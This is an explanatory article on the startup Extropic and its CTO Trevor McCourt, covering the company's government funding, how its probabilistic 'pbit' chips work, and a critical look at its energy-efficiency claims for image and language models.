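On 29 July 2026 Extropic signed a letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce for up to $75 million, more than five times the seed round. The money would come from the research office set up under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Extropic was one of seven companies that signed letters that day, for up to $874 million in total. The largest share, $300 million, is for the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries.

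The letter doesn't guarantee Extropic the $75 million, despite the word "gets" in Hemmadi's headline. Extropic describes the letter as non-binding and says the funding depends on a final agreement and on the company reaching project milestones. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* adds that the department must carry out further checks and approve each award. The department will also take a minority, non-controlling stake in every company it funds. Neither announcement gives the size of the stake or lists the milestones.

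Extropic plans to use the money to get the first clusters of its Z1 chip running, test them on generative AI tasks and make a revised version, Z1.5, at an American factory. The government is interested partly in the domestic manufacturing, because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from abroad, and factories the United States already has can make chips that work with older processes.

The only other sign of new investors is on the company's team page, which now lists E1 Ventures and RTX Ventures, the investment arm of the defence company RTX. Neither appeared in the 2023 announcement. The page gives no dates or amounts and mixes investors with advisers, so it doesn't establish that Extropic raised a second round.

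### Whether McCourt is still chief technology officer

The two dated company statements that call McCourt chief technology officer are from December 2023 and March 2024. Deep Tech Week's *Trevor McCourt*, an undated conference profile, lists McCourt as chief technology officer but calls them "co-founder and CEO" in the first line of the biography. "CEO" is almost certainly a mistake, since Extropic has called Verdon its chief executive from 2023 to 2026. Deep Tech Week's page on the company lists Verdon as chief executive and McCourt as chief technology officer. That page mentions THRML, a software library that Extropic released in October 2025, so it probably dates from that month or later.

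There is less evidence about McCourt's position in 2026. McCourt is the last author of a company paper published in a journal that year, but publication often comes long after the work. The July press release quotes only Verdon from the company and doesn't mention McCourt. *Z1T*, published on 4 September, lists four authors, and McCourt is not one of them. Neither omission means much alone, because companies often quote only their chief executive and *Z1T* is mainly about software. A search found no report that McCourt had left, and no source from the second half of 2026 confirming that they were still in the post.

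## The chips and papers McCourt worked on as CTO

In March 2024, McCourt and Verdon described an aluminium chip in Extropic's litepaper, *Ushering in the Thermodynamic Future*, which they signed "Gill and Trev". The chip worked only when cold enough to superconduct, meaning that current flows without resistance. Its basic circuits used Josephson junctions, as McCourt's qubits had, and consumed energy only when somebody set or read them. The litepaper called them probably the most energy-efficient neurons in the universe, but this does not count the energy needed to keep them cold.

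By October 2025, Extropic was presenting chips made of ordinary silicon transistors. The transistors use more energy than superconducting circuits, but they work at room temperature and avoid the immature supply chains that McCourt had objected to in quantum computing. They can also share a chip with their digital control circuitry. Many academic designs get their randomness from magnetic components that are hard to combine with transistors, and Extropic argued that this made those designs commercially unviable.

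The litepaper had already announced a room-temperature transistor version, so the change was not entirely a retreat from the company's first claims. Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors* reported both plans at the time. Extropic had intended the superconducting product for governments, banks and private clouds, but its main 2025 and 2026 announcements don't mention it. The litepaper promised gains of "many orders of magnitude" in speed as well as energy. In Extropic's September 2026 estimate for a small language model, its new chip runs less than twice as fast as an optimised program on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI.

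### How a pbit works

A transistor in a digital chip is normally either on or off. At much lower voltages it leaks, and electrons cross it one at a time at random moments. Extropic's circuits use this leakage, but it causes voltage fluctuations of only about 4 millivolts in a passive circuit of the smallest practical size. A transistor needs a change of around 26 millivolts to respond strongly.

Freitas, Massarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Taming non-equilibrium thermal fluctuations in subthreshold CMOS circuits*, describe a circuit that amplifies its own noise. McCourt is the last author, one of two contacts for the paper, and shares equal credit with Nahuel Freitas and Akhil Garlapati. The circuit is an inverter, a pair of transistors between a power supply and ground. Raising the supply voltage V multiplies the variance of the noise by:

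(1 + e^(V/2V_T)) / 2

V_T is the 26 millivolts mentioned above. At V = 6V_T, which is only 0.16 volts, the factor is about 10 and the fluctuations grow to about 12 millivolts.

The team tested the theory on a chip made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. They connected two inverters, varied the control voltages and recorded both outputs. A single model predicted the shape of the fluctuations, how the two voltages moved together, and a slight tendency for the pair to circulate in one direction. Random electron crossings accounted for about 70% of the signal's power. Much of the rest was slower noise, which engineers usually attribute to defects that trap and release charge. The experiments used only two or three inverters, so they are better evidence for the noise model than for how a large chip would perform.

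To make a pbit, Extropic adds a control voltage to this noise and feeds the result to a comparator. The comparator outputs a high voltage, read as 1, when its input is above a threshold, and a low voltage, read as 0, otherwise. Raising the control voltage makes the pbit spend more of its time at 1. In *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*, Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) measured a pbit whose state depended little on its earlier state after about 100 nanoseconds. It could therefore produce about 10 million nearly independent bits a second, using roughly 350 attojoules (billionths of a billionth of a joule) for each.

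### From one pbit to a network

One pbit is only a random number generator. To sample from an energy-based model, the chip connects many of them and lets each one influence its neighbours. Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) explains the procedure, which is called Gibbs sampling. In the formulas, state 1 counts as s = +1 and state 0 as s = −1. Each pbit has a bias b, and each connection has a weight w. An update has three steps:

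1. The pbit reads the states of its neighbours.
2. A small circuit computes the local field, f = b + Σ w s, where the sum runs over the neighbours.
3. The pbit becomes 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2f)), and otherwise becomes 0.

Suppose a pbit has a bias of −0.4 and three neighbours in states 1, 1 and 0, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2. State 0 counts as −1, so the field is −0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, and the pbit becomes 1 with probability 0.73. If the field were 0, the probability would be 0.5.

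This rule gives the right frequencies because changing the pbit from 0 to 1 lowers the energy by 2f. In the model, state 1 is therefore e^(2f) times as likely as state 0, and the update uses the same odds. Two pbits with no biases and a weight of 1 reproduce the earlier two-bit example. If one is at 1, the other becomes 1 with probability 0.88, and after many alternating updates each matching pair appears 44% of the time.

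Connected pbits can't update simultaneously. Two pbits whose connection favours matching values could start as 1 and 0, each copy the other, and end up as 0 and 1. Extropic therefore divides the network into two groups, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, with connections only between groups. All the pbits in one group update at once, then all those in the other. The time for a full round doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the number of rounds needed for a good sample can depend on it.

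### Why one large model is slow

The 2025 paper is mainly about reducing that number of rounds. An energy-based model trained on pictures of dogs and aeroplanes has low-energy valleys for each, separated by a high-energy region of pictures that are neither. Gibbs sampling moves in small steps, and the chance of climbing an energy barrier falls exponentially with its height. The chance is about 1 in 150 for a climb of 5 units and about 1 in 500 million for a climb of 20. A sampler that starts with a picture of a dog may therefore never reach one of an aeroplane. Making the model more accurate usually raises the barriers, which makes the problem worse.

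Jelinčič and colleagues instead use a chain of smaller models, an idea borrowed from the diffusion models behind many image generators. They randomly flip pixels in training images, in stages, until only noise is left. They train a separate energy-based model to reverse each stage. To generate an image, the system starts with random bits and runs these models in reverse order, passing each output to the next.

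Each step is easier because extra connections hold every pixel close to its value in the noisier image. For example, a single variable x with energy (x² − 1)² has valleys at −1 and 1. If the noisier value was −0.5, the connection might add a penalty of (2x + 1)². The total energy then has only one valley, at about −0.68, so there is no barrier to cross. Smaller noise steps allow a stronger penalty, but the chain needs more steps.

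Tall barriers could still develop late in training among the pbits that don't represent pixels. The team therefore measured how closely each model's state resembled its earlier state after the allowed number of rounds. It increased the penalty on models whose states changed too slowly, which kept training stable.

McCourt is the paper's corresponding author and shares equal credit with Andraž Jelinčič. According to the contributions statement, Jelinčič did most of the work on training and evaluation, while McCourt did most of the writing and energy estimation. Verdon made suggestions at the idea stage. Isaac Chuang, McCourt's co-author at MIT, advised him at the start and became an author in the December 2025 revision.

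### The estimate of 10,000 times less energy

McCourt's energy estimate is the basis of Extropic's best-known claim, that a chip of this kind could match a GPU on a simple image task with about 10,000 times less energy. Nobody had built the chip, so the team simulated it on GPUs and estimated its energy use from measurements of the pbit and models of the other circuits.

The task was to generate small black-and-white pictures of clothing like those in Fashion-MNIST, a standard image dataset. The team scored the pictures by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Each model in the chain had a 70 × 70 grid of pbits, most of them connected to 12 others. Of the 4,900 pbits, 834 represented data and the rest helped capture patterns.

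The detailed energy model gives about 1.6 nanojoules for 250 rounds of updates on one grid, so a chain of eight grids would use about 13 nanojoules per image. The closest GPU baseline was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that produces an image in one pass. It scored 27.4, compared with about 28 for a typical chain. In measurements on an Nvidia A100, it used about 150 microjoules per image, or 12,000 times as much as the chain would. An estimate based on the GPU's published specifications was 40 microjoules, which would reduce the ratio to about 3,100.

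The autoencoder is a reasonable choice, since the team's conventional diffusion models used far more energy. The estimate for the chip, about 1,300 attojoules per pbit update, is less certain. The measured pbit accounts for only about a quarter of that, and the rest is for calculating the local field, distributing the clock signal and communicating with neighbours. Jelinčič and colleagues acknowledge that their model almost certainly underestimates the energy a complete device would use, but they say detailed designs usually agree with such estimates to within a factor of ten, which would still leave a large advantage.

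Scaling beyond this task is harder. Adding pbits without adding connections sometimes made the pictures worse, and the team saw no reason why a wiring pattern that suits a chip should also suit complicated data. They therefore combined the chip with a conventional neural network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a hybrid matched a conventional image generator whose neural network was nearly eight times larger. But the hybrid also needed 8 million parameters on the probabilistic side, compared with about 500,000 in the entire conventional generator, and its FID of about 60 was poor. The experiment shows that a chain can replace much of a neural network, at least at low image quality.

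Extropic funded what it called an independent replication. The December revision links to the replication code in an account that appears to belong to Peter Schillinger, who had by then become a co-author with an Extropic affiliation. Publishing the code makes the simulations easier to check, but nobody could measure the chip's energy use because the chip didn't exist.

*npj Unconventional Computing* published the paper in 2026 with the same seven authors. The main estimate was still about 10,000, and the pbit was still the only part the team had built, according to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*. The December revision called the work a "design template", which fits the evidence better than the bolder wording The Quantum Insider quotes from the journal text, "a compelling case for significant investment".

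### X0, XTR-0 and Z1

Extropic announced its first silicon hardware in October 2025. Its *Inside X0 and XTR-0* (2025) describes X0 as a test chip for the company's noise models and random circuits. Besides pbits, the chip has circuits that choose among several options or produce continuous random voltages. The company said X0 was too small to be commercially useful. XTR-0 is a desktop board that connects X0 chips to an ordinary processor and an FPGA, a digital chip that users can rewire through software. By summer 2026, Extropic had made dozens of XTR-0 systems and sent them to early users.

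Improve the News' *Extropic Unveils Thermodynamic 10,000x Energy Saving AI Chips*, an unsigned digest, reports that sceptics see XTR-0 as "recycled stochastic computing" without scalable benchmarks. They also object that analog circuits vary from one chip to the next. The basic idea is old, as Extropic acknowledges by citing decades of academic designs, and the objection about benchmarks remains valid. On variation, Jelinčič and colleagues simulated about 200 versions of the pbit for each of three manufacturing conditions and found that it worked reliably. Extropic also calibrates X0's circuits individually at the factory. These are reasonable answers for a test chip, but measurements from a large chip would be much stronger evidence.

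The first large chip is Z1, which Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026) introduced in the summer. It has 269,568 pbits, each connected to 16 neighbours except near the edges. Extropic gives its update rate as more than 50 million per second, its power as under one watt and its width as less than 12 millimetres. The design has been through tape-out, meaning that Extropic has sent it to a factory. Early access is planned for 2027, in three forms:

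- a small stick with two chips
- a card with 16 chips, or about 4.3 million pbits
- a cluster with a billion pbits, which would need about 3,700 chips, or 232 cards.

In 2025, McCourt's team expected a million pbits to fit on a chip 6 millimetres wide. If Z1 is close to its maximum width, it uses about 15 times as much area per pbit. Extropic's 2026 estimate of the energy per update is 13,000 attojoules, about ten times the figure used in the clothing benchmark. With the new figure, the calculated energy advantage over the GPU falls from about 12,000 times to 1,200 times based on the GPU's measured energy use, or to about 300 times based on its specifications. This comparison is rough because Z1 has more connections than the simulated chip, and the increase in energy per update is within the factor of ten that the team allowed for. The summer announcement still advertised gains of "up to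 10,000x" for suitable tasks.

Other groups are also working on large probabilistic computers. UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* describes a machine with nearly four times as many pbits as Z1. Its principal investigator, Kerem Çamsarı, who also co-founded a competing startup, says what matters is whether such hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed. In December 2025, Tohoku University's *New Fully Digital Design Paves the Way for Scalable Probabilistic Computing* announced a digital pbit developed with Çamsarı's university and TSMC, so Extropic's noisy transistor circuits are not the only design that ordinary chip factories could make.

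No source describes what McCourt personally did on X0, XTR-0 or Z1. The papers on the noise circuit, the proposed architecture and its energy use are clearer evidence of McCourt's own work. McCourt is not an author of the two 2026 software papers. Torx, led by Verdon, lets programmers build trainable programs out of random steps. Thermalizers, whose first author is Mirko Amico, converts those programs into energy-based models that fit the chip.

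### Running a language model on Z1

In *Z1T*, Extropic tried to adapt transformers to the chip. A Z1 pbit with fixed neighbours has an average value of tanh(f), a smooth curve between −1 and 1 that neural networks often use, so the chip can do part of a network's calculation by averaging many samples. Each input number takes four pbits, so 16 connections allow only four inputs per output, compared with 512 in an ordinary transformer of the same width.

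Extropic estimates that a four-layer model would use 0.29 microjoules per token (a word or piece of a word) on Z1 chips and an FPGA. An Nvidia H100 GPU would use 40.9 microjoules if it achieved 10% of its peak arithmetic rate. The claim of more than 100 times better efficiency comes from this ratio of about 139. The ratio falls to 28 if the H100 achieves 50% of its peak rate, and to 14 if it achieves 100%. Extropic says that large language models typically reach about 40%, but very sparse ones often do much worse.

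Several assumptions favour Z1. Its energy figure is a projection from X0 and leaves out the energy needed to move data between the Z1 chips and the FPGA. The GPU runs the sparse network as though it were dense, so more than 99% of the weights in many of its multiplications are zero. A fairer comparison would be with the conventional model that uses the least energy while predicting text equally well.

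The largest omission is the final readout, which scores every token in the vocabulary. The model uses GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and represents each with 512 numbers, so the readout needs about 26 million multiplications. The rest of the model has only 11.6 million parameters. If a GPU handled the readout and everything else used no energy, the total energy would fall by only about 31%, assuming the GPU was equally efficient on all parts of the model. With the readout on the FPGA, Extropic's estimate rises from 0.29 to 136 microjoules. McCourt had made a similar argument in 2024 against chips that speed up only matrix multiplication. The readout would be a smaller share of the work in a larger model.

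The sparse design also takes more computation to train. Extropic extrapolates that it would need about ten times as much as a conventional design to match the smallest GPT-2 model, from 2019. The models Extropic trained for this comparison were still clearly worse at predicting text.

*AI Inference Needs New Hardware*, from the rival company Normal Computing, objects that probabilistic bits require users to train new models. Jelinčič and colleagues' general reply is that today's models evolved to suit GPUs, so different hardware should have different models. Torx and Thermalizers may make those models easier to build, but the objection still applies to the transformer in *Z1T*, which had to be designed and trained specifically for Z1.
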